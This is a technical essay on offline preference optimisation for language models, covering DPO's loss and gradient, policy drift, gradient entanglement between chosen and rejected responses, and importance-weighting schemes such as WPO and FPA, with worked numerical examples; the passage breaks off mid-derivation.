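# Correcting offline preference optimisation for policy drift: stop-gradient weights and extrapolated logits

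## Why training on fixed preference pairs falls behind the policy

Offline preference optimisation methods fine-tune a language model on a fixed set of response pairs. Each pair holds two answers to the same prompt, and people or another model judge which is better before training starts. Training then goes over the same pairs repeatedly while the model changes.

The best-known of these methods is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The usual method before it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to human comparisons, then has the language model write new responses and trains it towards those that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single classification loss on the pairs could replace both steps, with no sampling from the model during training. DPO is still in use. In *Lecture 6* of a course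 on post-training, Lambert lists the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, among those trained with it in 2025, though he thinks it leads to a solid model rather than the best one.

Offline preference optimisation doesn't sample new responses during training, so all its preference pairs date from before the first update. Each update moves the model further from whatever produced those pairs, and this growing difference is called policy drift.

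### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a logit, a plain real number, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{h_v}}{\sum_u e^{h_u}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the response so far and $h_v$ is the logit of token $v$. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

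$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual reinforcement learning term, policy, for this distribution over responses. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. A solution of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (here about −31.6).

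A preference pair is then a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$: a prompt, a chosen response ($w$ for winning) and a rejected response ($l$ for losing). One more ingredient is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the current policy minus its log-probability under the reference, so it tells how far training has moved that response up or down. The margin $m$ is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus the log-ratio of the rejected one:

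$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

At the start of training the two policies are identical and every margin is zero.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO begins from the RLHF objective, which is to maximise the expected reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

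$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Nobody can compute the normalising constant $Z(x)$ cheaply, because it sums over all possible responses. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only a difference of rewards. It puts the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is $\sigma(\beta m)$, and the loss is its negative logarithm, averaged over the dataset:

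$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma(\beta m)\right]$$

To see what one update does, differentiate the loss for a single pair. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference is frozen, so only the current policy's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of $u = \beta m$. Write $s(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the score of a response, the direction in parameter space that raises its log-probability fastest. Gradient descent then moves the parameters along

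$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = C_w\, s(y_w) - C_l\, s(y_l), \qquad C_w = C_l = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

In the general form, shown in the left-hand formula, the rejected coefficient times the rejected score is subtracted from the chosen coefficient times the chosen score. Many other losses on pairs fit this form with their own coefficients. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used it in the first version of its method, FPA, which keeps the scores and changes only the coefficients. $C_w$ and $C_l$ are always equal in DPO, but they generally differ in SimPER, one of the losses the paper treated, because each response's coefficient there depends on its own length-normalised probability.

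The gradients also shrink as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the first version of FPA, the coefficient is 0.05 at a margin of zero, 0.027 at a margin of 10 and 0.005 at a margin of 30. With $\beta = 0.5$, it starts higher, at 0.25, but drops to 0.003 at a margin of 10. This helps explain Lambert's point that a large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference, while a small one lets it move further away. When the policy has the order wrong, the margin is negative and the coefficient rises towards its maximum of $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

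Two properties of the coefficient cause problems later. First, it depends only on the margin, so it shrinks in the same way whether the chosen response has become more likely or both responses have become less likely, with the rejected one falling further. Second, it never reaches zero, so the push weakens but doesn't stop on its own. When one solution to a mathematics problem is correct and the other is not, the preference is certain, and the Bradley–Terry model can represent certainty only with an infinite difference in reward. Oh and colleagues, in material from the first version, conclude from earlier work that the optimum therefore gives the rejected solution a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

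### Offline, online, off-policy, on-policy

The literature uses the terms offline, online, on-policy and off-policy loosely. *BPO* (2024) gives the clearest definitions, which it takes from reinforcement learning. Offline training uses a static dataset collected beforehand. Online training adds new samples from intermediate versions of the policy during training. Data are on-policy when they come from the same distribution as the policy currently learning from them, and off-policy otherwise.

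Online training is not always on-policy. Suppose a run samples ten thousand responses, makes a hundred updates on them and then samples again. The run is online, but its data are slightly off-policy from the second update onwards.

The original DPO recipe is offline. It samples two responses per prompt from the reference policy, has people label them, and trains on the resulting pairs. The first version of FPA used a similar procedure for mathematics. It sampled eight solutions to every training problem in MATH and GSM8K, sorted them into correct and incorrect by matching the final answer, and discarded problems where all eight were correct or all eight were incorrect. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this left 28,783 pairs from MATH and 12,677 from GSM8K.

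Such data are offline throughout training. They are nearly on-policy at step zero and become increasingly off-policy afterwards. They are not fully on-policy at the start because sampling at a temperature of 0.7 sharpens the distribution, and because pairing produces as many incorrect solutions as correct ones, however rarely the model errs. The runs could last 25,000 updates with a batch size of 64. If a batch holds 64 pairs, a full-length run would pass over each pair dozens of times, though early stopping could end it sooner.

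Other authors draw the lines elsewhere:

- *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) reserves "offline" for the responses that came with a dataset, and calls responses that the model itself generated before training "off-policy".
- *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) counts a response as on-policy if the reference policy gives it more than some small probability, which is a much weaker condition than having come from the current policy.
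- Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a usage in which preference data are "on-policy" when some of the responses come from the model in training, mixed in with those of others.

At the start of DPO training, every margin is zero, so every pair gets the same coefficient, $\beta/2$, no matter how improbable its responses are. At that point, the formula does not support the claim accompanying the weak definition in *P$^2$-DPO*, that the sigmoid factor eliminates DPO's gradient on strictly off-policy responses. Separately, a rare response may saturate sooner once its log-probability starts to move.

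### One pair, two lags

Oh and colleagues, in the revised version of their paper, motivate FPA with an incorrect solution that has a fairly high probability now and is about to lose much of it. Numbers make the case easier to follow. Take a prompt whose answer is a single token, so that probabilities stay readable. The starting model gives the rejected answer 0.70, the chosen answer 0.20 and all other answers together 0.10. Three updates later the rejected answer is down to 0.10. (Real updates are much smaller; three large ones keep the table short. The probabilities are made up, and the coefficients follow from the DPO formula with $\beta = 0.1$.)

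| | Rejected | Chosen | Other answers | Margin | DPO coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.050 |
| After update 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.048 |
| After update 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.95 | 0.045 |
| After update 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 3.04 | 0.042 |

The first three columns of numbers show the data lag. After update 3, the model gives the rejected answer one time in ten. The dataset came from a model that gave it seven times in ten and still contains it as often as before, so each further pass lowers its probability again. The other answers have grown from a tenth of the model's output to three tenths. No pair contains them, so no update targets them directly, but they can still grow because the network shares its parameters across all prompts and responses. An update aimed at two answers therefore also changes the probabilities of the rest.

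*Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) scored 4,134 fixed pairs on how useful their gradients were at steps 50, 150 and 250 of a run. The rank correlation between early and late scores fell below 0.5, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. Some of this change is built into the score, which includes the sigmoid of the margin, because the margin changes with the policy. The result is therefore good evidence that the best pairs to train on change during a run, but weaker evidence that stale pairs do harm.

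*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) raises the concern that the policy learns from the reference policy's text but must generate its own at deployment, and that these loss functions restrain it only weakly once it is far from the reference. Lambert also mentions where the responses come from as one proposed reason why offline methods have a lower performance ceiling than online ones.

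Some evidence suggests that off-policy pairs are not always worse. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared pairs sampled from the current policy with pairs from other models, and found that training Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on its own samples lowered its performance. The paper concludes that distribution mismatch is not the only factor in alignment and perhaps not the main one. According to Lambert, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 both took their chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and their rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, on the theory that the contrast within a pair matters more than which model wrote the responses. Their data were off-policy before the first update, but the recipe still worked well enough for release. Data lag occurs in any offline run, but its effect on performance depends on the model and the data.

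The last column shows the coefficient lag. The update that took the rejected answer from 0.25 to 0.10 used the coefficient from the row above, 0.045, because a coefficient can only depend on probabilities the policy has already reached. DPO's shrinking coefficient also does little to slow the updates in this example, falling by about 15 per cent while the rejected answer loses six sevenths of its probability.

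The coefficient shrinks much more on long responses. Suppose the probability of each token in a 300-token rejected solution falls from 0.90 to 0.81 while the chosen solution's probability stays the same. The margin is then 31.6 and the coefficient is 0.004, less than a tenth of its starting value, but the coefficient reaches this value only after the probabilities have fallen. In the one-token case, weighting the rejected response by its own probability would reduce the update more sharply, as the weight falls from 0.70 to 0.10, but no earlier. Oh and colleagues call such weighting reactive because gradient entanglement may already have caused damage by the time the weight drops. Gradient entanglement means that pushing down a rejected solution also pushes down a chosen one that shares many of its steps.

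Every gradient method works from current values, and smaller steps can make the delay between a change in probability and the next coefficient arbitrarily short, but they don't change the coefficient at any given probability. If a policy's probability falls through 0.50 and 0.25 in a thousand tiny steps, it meets the same coefficients at those points as it would in two large steps, and in the limit of very small steps it follows the same path. To slow the fall earlier, the coefficient has to depend on something besides the current probability.

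### Which remedy addresses which lag

Fresh sampling removes the data lag. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) applies it to IPO, a relative of DPO that replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error, $(m - \tfrac{1}{2\tau})^2$. This gives the margin $m$ a finite target, with $\tau$ in the role of $\beta$. The offline version averages the error over pairs from a static distribution. The online version differs only in averaging it over pairs from the current policy, with a stop-gradient so that the optimiser does not differentiate through the sampling.

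In the example, fresh sampling after update 3 would produce the rejected answer one time in ten and one of the other answers three times in ten, and a person or an automated judge would then have to assess them. Offline training avoids both the sampling and the judging. Even with fresh data, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out, the policy can learn only from what it produces, so good behaviour that it rarely shows remains hard to reinforce. Fresh sampling also doesn't affect the coefficient lag, because the loss still weights each new pair by present probabilities.

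Reweighting addresses part of the data lag without new samples. The rejected answer's probability has fallen from 0.70 to 0.10, so a stored copy should count about one seventh as much as before. Current-policy weights apply this correction inside the loss, and the importance-sampling paper uses it to estimate an on-policy objective from offline pairs. Weights only change how much stored responses count, so they cannot add responses missing from the dataset. They also lag as much as any other quantity that depends on present probabilities.

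Extrapolation addresses the coefficient lag. FPA extends the movement from the reference policy's logits to the current policy's logits, treats the result as an estimate of the future policy, and computes the coefficients from that estimate. After update 1, with the rejected answer's probability at 0.50 and falling, the estimate would be below 0.50, so a probability-based weight would fall ahead of the answer's actual probability. Before the first update there is no movement to extend, so the estimate equals the current policy and cannot lower the weight early. FPA does not reduce the data lag, because it trains on the same stored responses. The other answers, which make up three in ten by the end of the example, are still in none of the pairs.

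## Checking whether drift is harming a run

A falling DPO loss shows only that margins are growing. Suppose one pair has log-ratios of +2 (chosen) and −8 (rejected), and another has −20 and −30. Both margins are 10, so both pairs have the same loss (0.31 with $\beta = 0.1$). But the chosen response in the first pair is about seven times more likely than under the reference policy, while the one in the second is nearly 500 million times less likely.

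It takes more than the loss to tell such pairs apart. The useful things to log are:

- The log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected responses, plotted separately and averaged over a fixed set of held-out pairs. A second plot, with each log-ratio divided by the response's length, keeps a few long responses from dominating.
- The norms of the two scores, $\|s(y_w)\|$ and $\|s(y_l)\|$, and the cosine of the angle between them. These are gradients of the plain log-probabilities, before any coefficient or minus sign. Each costs a backward pass, so a few dozen pairs per checkpoint will have to do.
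- The coefficients $C_w$ and $C_l$, including any division by length.
- Validation accuracy on answers that the policy samples itself. Nothing else on this list covers responses outside the pairs.

### When one update lowers the chosen response

With a learning rate $\eta$, one gradient step on a single pair changes the parameters by $\Delta\theta = \eta\,[C_w\, s(y_w) - C_l\, s(y_l)]$. To first order, the log-probability of a response changes by the inner product of its score with $\Delta\theta$:

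$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx \eta\left[C_w \|s(y_w)\|^2 - C_l \langle s(y_w), s(y_l)\rangle\right]$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx \eta\left[C_w \langle s(y_w), s(y_l)\rangle - C_l \|s(y_l)\|^2\right]$$

Each response's change depends on the other's gradient, an effect called gradient entanglement. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, where they derived these equations for a broad family of pairwise losses.

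If the inner product is zero or negative, the chosen response rises whatever the coefficients are. If it is positive, the chosen response rises only when

$$\frac{C_l}{C_w} < \frac{\|s(y_w)\|^2}{\langle s(y_w), s(y_l)\rangle}$$

The probability of the rejected response falls only when the same ratio of coefficients is above $\langle s(y_w), s(y_l)\rangle / \|s(y_l)\|^2$. So there is a range of ratios in which the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected response becomes less likely.

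If the chosen gradient has norm 1, the rejected gradient has norm 1.5 and the cosine between them is 0.9, their inner product is $1 \times 1.5 \times 0.9 = 1.35$. The threshold is then $1/1.35 = 0.74$ for the chosen response and $1.35/2.25 = 0.60$ for the rejected response. The table gives the changes in log-probability in units of $\eta C_w$.

| Rejected coefficient ÷ chosen coefficient | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
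|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (DPO) | −0.35 | −0.90 |
| 0.74 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 0.67 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| 0.60 | +0.19 | 0 |
| 0.50 | +0.33 | +0.23 |

DPO's equal coefficients make the chosen response less likely here, even though the margin grows by 0.55. If the norms and the cosine stayed the same, the chosen log-ratio would fall to about −6.4 by the time the margin reached 10, making the chosen response nearly 600 times less likely than under the reference model. DPO's coefficient would do little to slow this, because the margin grows slowly when both responses become less likely together.

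With equal coefficients, the chosen response's probability falls only if the cosine exceeds the chosen gradient's norm divided by the rejected gradient's norm, a ratio of 0.67 in this example. If the norms are equal, DPO cannot lower that probability to first order. A high cosine is therefore a warning sign only when the rejected gradient is longer, which Yuan and colleagues report is often the case. If the chosen gradient is much longer, both responses can become more likely. This matters most in safety training, where the rejected responses are the ones the model should stop giving.

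A high cosine narrows the window. The lower end is the ratio of the norms multiplied by the cosine, and the upper end is that ratio divided by the cosine. At a cosine of 0.9 the window runs from 0.60 to 0.74, and at 0.99 it runs only from 0.66 to 0.67. A fixed ratio of coefficients is unlikely to stay inside such a narrow window for every pair throughout training.

The condition describes plain gradient descent on one pair. A real update averages many pairs, and optimisers such as AdamW rescale every parameter separately, which changes the relevant norms and cosine. A more direct check is to save the model before an ordinary update and compare the log-probabilities of some chosen responses before and after. The norms and cosine are then more useful for explaining a fall in those log-probabilities than for predicting one.

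### Shared tokens and falling chosen probabilities

*Smaug* (2024), by Pal and colleagues, is an early account of the problem. According to Yuan and colleagues, it reported that DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses when the two responses in a pair had a small edit distance, meaning that changing a few tokens turns one into the other. Solutions to mathematics problems are often like this, since a wrong solution may have the same words as the right one before and after an arithmetic slip.

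Yuan and colleagues worked out what happens to each token of the chosen response when the two responses differ in one place:

- Before the difference, both responses have the same tokens in the same contexts. Their gradients are identical there, and equal coefficients cancel them exactly.
- At the difference, the chosen token rises and the rejected one falls.
- After the difference, the tokens are the same again but the contexts are not. The analysis borrows an assumption from *Smaug*, that the model is surer of these shared tokens after the chosen token than after the rejected one. A token the model is less sure of has a larger gradient, so the downward push from the rejected response wins, and the shared tokens lose probability in the chosen response too.

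The chosen response loses more probability when the shared ending is longer. The updates to the shared opening cancel only because DPO gives the chosen and rejected responses equal coefficients. A smaller rejected coefficient would push the opening's probability up overall, and a larger one would push it down.

To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model, to label the sentiment of tweets, varying only the wording of the labels. In one dataset the label was a single token, "Positive" or "Negative". In others the same word was followed by a short ending ("sentiment") or a long one ("sentiment based on my judgement"). The chosen log-probability rose only in the single-token case, and it fell further with the long ending than with the short one. The cosine between the two gradients was negative for most of the single-token run. It was positive with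 either ending, and higher with the long one. The gradients for the tokens "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words had much higher cosines, some close to 1.

This is good evidence that shared text aligns the gradients, because little else differed between the datasets. It is weaker evidence for the exact threshold, because in the runs with endings the chosen log-probability fell even though the measured gradients did not violate the condition. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose in those runs.

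They also trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with a range of losses on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries. DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, and so did R-DPO, which adds a correction for length. SPPO, which sets a separate target for each response, raised the chosen log-probability and lowered the rejected one. This fits the formula, because SPPO's rejected coefficient is smaller than its chosen one. Losses with an extra term for the chosen log-probability, such as DPOP from *Smaug*, also raised that log-probability. So even with the same pairs, whether drift lowers the chosen log-probability depends partly on the loss.

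### The pilot study on IMDb, HH and MATH

Summaries and tweet labels are short. Oh and colleagues wanted to know whether the problem is worse for long mathematical solutions, and the revised version of their paper includes a pilot study on three datasets. IMDb contains film reviews to classify, and each answer is a single token. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH) contains pairs of assistant replies of moderate length. In MATH, the chosen responses are long correct solutions and the rejected ones are long incorrect solutions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each dataset for up to 25,000 steps with a batch size of 64, and recorded the angle between the two updates and the norms of the two gradients.

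On MATH, the updates for the preferred and dispreferred responses were much more opposed than on IMDb or HH, which means that their scores were more aligned. The update for a dispreferred response has a minus sign in front of its score, so two scores with a cosine of 0.9, about 26 degrees apart, give updates about 154 degrees apart. Comparing a run with this study therefore requires first checking whether the plot shows the angle between the scores or the angle between the updates.

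On MATH, the gradients of incorrect solutions also had consistently larger norms than those of correct ones. So the kind of data FPA is meant for showed two of the conditions that contribute to a fall in the chosen response's probability, aligned scores and a rejected gradient with a larger norm.

The study doesn't show how much of this comes from shared tokens, because the three datasets also differ in length and subject, the model specialised in mathematics, and only the MATH pairs came from a larger related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The GPT-2 experiment isolates the effect of shared text much better, but on a toy task. Together, the two experiments are fairly convincing evidence that mathematics is at risk, but measuring the cosine on one's own model and dataset is much more reliable than using a value from another.

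### Does the gradient grow as one over the probability?

Oh and colleagues attribute the larger gradients of incorrect solutions to the norm of the score, which they say, citing earlier work, is proportional to $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Lowering the probability of an incorrect solution would then enlarge its gradient, which would lower the probability further, and this cycle could end in collapse.

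The softmax formula doesn't bear this out. For a single token $v$ with probability $p$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to the logit of token $u$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(v)}{\partial h_u} = \mathbb{1}[u = v] - \pi(u)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[u=v]$ is 1 for the token itself and 0 for every other token. The squared norm of this gradient is therefore

$$(1-p)^2 + \sum_{u \neq v} \pi(u)^2$$

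The other probabilities add up to $1-p$, so their squares add up to at most $(1-p)^2$. The norm therefore lies between $1-p$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$, so it never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$. The factor of $1/\pi$ in the identity $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla\pi / \pi$ cancels with a factor of $\pi$ in $\nabla \pi$.

Yuan and colleagues consider a model in which only the last layer learns and the probability is spread evenly over $M$ tokens. The squared norm of a token's score is $(M-1)/M$ times a constant. As $M$ goes from 2 to 1,000, the token's probability falls by a factor of 500 and the norm rises by about 41 per cent.

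The gap is far wider for whole responses. In the 300-token rejected solution from the previous section, each token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.81. The solution's probability therefore falls by a factor of about fifty trillion, and a norm proportional to $1/\pi$ would grow by the same factor. But the upper bound on the actual norm, taken over the logits at all 300 positions, rises only from 2.4 to 4.7.

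The gradient of a rejected response grows as its tokens go from likely to unlikely, then levels off. This can give incorrect solutions somewhat larger gradients if the model is less sure of their tokens. The gradient with respect to the model's parameters also depends on how strongly each parameter affects the logits, which changes during training. This gradient can still become very large, and in the revised version of the FPA paper, one collapsing run showed a sharp spike in its gradient norm. However, a factor of $1/\pi$ in the score does not cause such spikes.

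### The rejected log-probability has no floor

An unweighted penalty is unstable because the log-probability of a rejected response has no lower bound, and the gradient pushing it down approaches full strength as the probability goes to zero. Chosen responses don't have this problem, since their log-probability can't rise above zero and the gradient pushing it up fades as the probability approaches 1.

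Suppose there are only two answers, each starting with a probability of 0.5, and every update moves the difference between their logits by $1-p$, where $p$ is the trained answer's current probability. After 1,000 updates that push an answer up, the logits differ by about 7 and the answer has a probability of 0.999, whereas after 1,000 updates that push it down, the logits differ by nearly 1,000.

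Almost all of that second movement is useless. At a log-probability of −20, the model would give the answer about twice in a billion samples, so lowering it to −1,000 makes no practical difference to what the model writes. But each step still changes parameters that the model also uses for other answers. As long as the inner product with some correct solution is positive, every further step down also lowers that solution's probability.

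DPO's shrinking coefficient slows the fall in the rejected log-ratio but never stops it. The sign in a log that drift is harming the run is a rejected log-ratio that keeps falling long after the policy has stopped producing anything like the rejected responses, particularly if the chosen log-ratio falls too.

### When both should fall

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) argues that a fall in the chosen response's probability, treated so far as damage, can be desirable. The argument concerns coverage, or how well the dataset includes the responses a good policy would give. A dataset often lacks the best response. The chosen response is then only the better of two mediocre ones, and an improving policy should take probability from both. The paper also introduces HyPO, which adds unlabelled samples from the current policy to DPO.

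The formal version assumes that the model scores responses by a weighted sum of features. If the stored responses cover those features well enough, comparing two of them also gives information about responses that are not in the data. Song and colleagues state that, on some datasets, DPO then raises the probability of the best response, which is absent from the data, without raising that of any stored response. The three-response example in their proof does not show this as printed, because it gives the absent response the lowest reward. Swapping the two reward weights fixes the example.

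Here is a repaired example with rounder numbers. Three responses start at a probability of one third each. Two are in the data, and judges prefer one to the other 73 times in 100, which under the Bradley–Terry model is a difference in reward of 1. With $\beta = 1$, any policy with a margin of 1 between the two minimises the DPO loss. Two such policies are:

| | Usually rejected | Usually chosen | Not in the data |
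|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Policy A | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Policy B | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

Suppose the judges care about one feature, and the third response beats the chosen one on it by as much as the chosen one beats the rejected one. Then policy A has generalised correctly and is the exact solution of the RLHF objective. If the third response is gibberish instead, policy A writes gibberish two-thirds of the time, but the DPO loss and both log-ratios are the same as in the first case.

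Song and colleagues simulated both situations. In the first simulation, there were 100 responses with 16 features each, and 10,000 preference pairs came from the first 50, which excluded the best response. DPO lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the missing best response, as did an online method with a learned reward model. In the second, 500 responses shared no features and had random rewards, and the preference pairs covered half of them. DPO still moved probability to the uncovered half, although the pairs gave no information about whether those responses were good.

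Language models share features between responses, so they are closer to the first simulation, though it is unclear how close. Sharing features also causes gradient entanglement. Training on a comparison can therefore make a better answer more likely, but the penalty on a response can also make a correct step less likely. The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Yuan and colleagues limit their concern to data in which the chosen responses are ones the model ought to give, such as human demonstrations or the outputs of a stronger model, and accept that the ideal movement is unclear for other data.

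Mathematics is a case in between. There is no obvious reason to make a chosen solution less likely, since it is correct, but a problem has many correct solutions, and a policy loses nothing by moving from one to another. The revised FPA paper uses a baseline called Off-RL, an offline policy gradient that weights each response by its reward times its length-normalised probability. Training with Off-RL lowered the log-probabilities of both correct and incorrect solutions, but still raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven benchmarks from 38.75 to 46.26 per cent. In a longer run, the log-probabilities kept falling and accuracy eventually dropped sharply.

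Whether a fall is harmful depends on where the probability goes, and the pairs can't show that. Finding out requires generating answers to validation problems with the policy and checking them. If accuracy keeps rising while the chosen log-ratio falls, the probability is going to other correct solutions, and there is no reason yet to change the loss. If accuracy stalls or drops while both log-ratios fall, the drift is probably harmful, and a cosine above the ratio of the norms would suggest that entanglement is the reason. Other losses require comparing their own coefficients with the threshold.

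Small changes in accuracy mean little. At 70 per cent accuracy on 500 problems with one sample each, the standard error is about two percentage points, so detecting a modest loss takes several samples per problem or a decline over several checkpoints. It also helps to track the log-ratios of correct solutions held back from training, which are available for many problems when the data come from eight samples per problem. If these log-ratios fall as fast as those of the correct solutions used in training, the damage has probably spread beyond the training pairs, though only sampling can rule out that other correct solutions have gained probability.

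## Weighting pairs by the current policy behind a stop-gradient

Importance weighting turns an average over one distribution into an average over another. If the stored responses came from a data source $\pi_b$, and the aim is to average some quantity $f$ over the current policy's responses, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_b}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_b(y \mid x)}\, f(y)\right]$$

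The identity is exact if the data source can produce every response the policy can. The factor of one seventh in the earlier one-token example is such a ratio.

The ratio for a response is the product of its per-token ratios, so it becomes extreme for long responses. A 200-token response with a ratio of 0.98 at every token gets a weight of 0.018, while one with a ratio of 1.01 at every token gets 7.3. The second response counts over 400 times as much as the first, even though the two policies differ by at most 2 per cent on any token.

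A few responses then dominate every average. Suppose the logarithm of the per-token ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 10,000 weighted responses are about as informative as 1,350 unweighted ones if each response has 200 tokens, and about as informative as three if each has 800.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual substitute in reinforcement learning, which multiplies each token's gradient by that token's own ratio. This is biased because it leaves out how much more or less likely the preceding tokens have become, but classical theory still guarantees improvement if the two policies stay close.

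Length normalisation is another substitute. It takes the $|y|$-th root of a response's probability, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens:

$$\bar p(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Taking the same root of the ratios above gives weights of 0.98 and 1.01. These are stable and keep the direction of the correction, but they differ by only 3 per cent instead of 400-fold. Length normalisation also gives a 10-token response with a ratio of 0.98 per token the same weight as a 200-token one, although their exact weights are 0.82 and 0.018.

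Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, avoided the long product by redefining the action. The policy picks one of the two stored responses instead of writing its own, and the data source picks each with probability ½. The policy picks the chosen response with probability $\rho = \pi_\theta(y_w)/(\pi_\theta(y_w)+\pi_\theta(y_l))$, so the importance ratio never exceeds 2. Maximising the expected preference gives both responses a coefficient of $\rho(1-\rho)$. But $\rho$ still depends on whole-response probabilities. If the chosen response is 10 units of log-probability behind the rejected one, the coefficient is about 0.00005, so the model learns almost nothing from a pair it ranks badly wrong.

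### How WPO derives its weights

Exact importance weights also require the data source's probabilities, which nobody has when the responses came from people or a closed model. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) does without them. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, start from a thought experiment:

1. Turn the dataset into a labelling function. Given a prompt and two responses, it returns the stored preference if that pair is in the dataset, and nothing otherwise.
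2. Draw a prompt from the dataset and sample two responses from the current policy. Keep the pair if the function can label it, and discard it if not.
3. Repeat this indefinitely, then run DPO on the pairs that remain.

Nobody could run this. At a probability of 0.9 per token, the chance of regenerating one particular pair of 300-token responses is below one in $10^{27}$. But the frequencies are known in advance, since each stored pair would turn up in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. Multiplying each pair's DPO loss by that product has the same effect:

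$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{sg}\big[w(y_w)\,w(y_l)\big]\,\log\sigma(\beta m)\Big]$$

The stop-gradient $\text{sg}[\cdot]$ keeps the value of a quantity but sets its derivative to zero. In its simplest form, $w(y)$ is the length-normalised probability $\bar p(y)$.

The thought experiment yields a weight with no denominator because it counts every stored pair once. This weight reproduces the policy's relative frequencies among the stored pairs, but doesn't correct for how those pairs were collected. If the current policy had written the whole dataset, likely responses would already appear more often. The exact importance weight of every response would therefore be 1, but WPO's simplest weight would favour the likely responses again.

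The uncalibrated weight is also higher for prompts on which the model is confident. Zhou and colleagues wanted every on-policy response to have a weight near 1, so they calibrated the weights token by token. Greedy alignment divides each token's probability by that of the most likely token at that position. Sampled alignment, the default, divides it by $\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)^2$, the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at temperature 1.

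A small calculation shows the effect. Take two long responses, both sampled from the policy. In one, the model always chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. In the other, it always chooses between four tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their typical weights are:

| | No alignment | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident response | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Unsure response | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

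Both responses are fully on-policy, but without alignment the confident one counts more than twice as much. Sampled alignment nearly removes the difference.

### What the stop-gradient prevents

Write $W = w(y_w)\,w(y_l)$ for the weight of the pair and $\ell = -\log\sigma(\beta m)$ for its DPO loss. Without a stop-gradient, the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta (W\ell) = W\,\nabla_\theta \ell + \ell\,\nabla_\theta W$$

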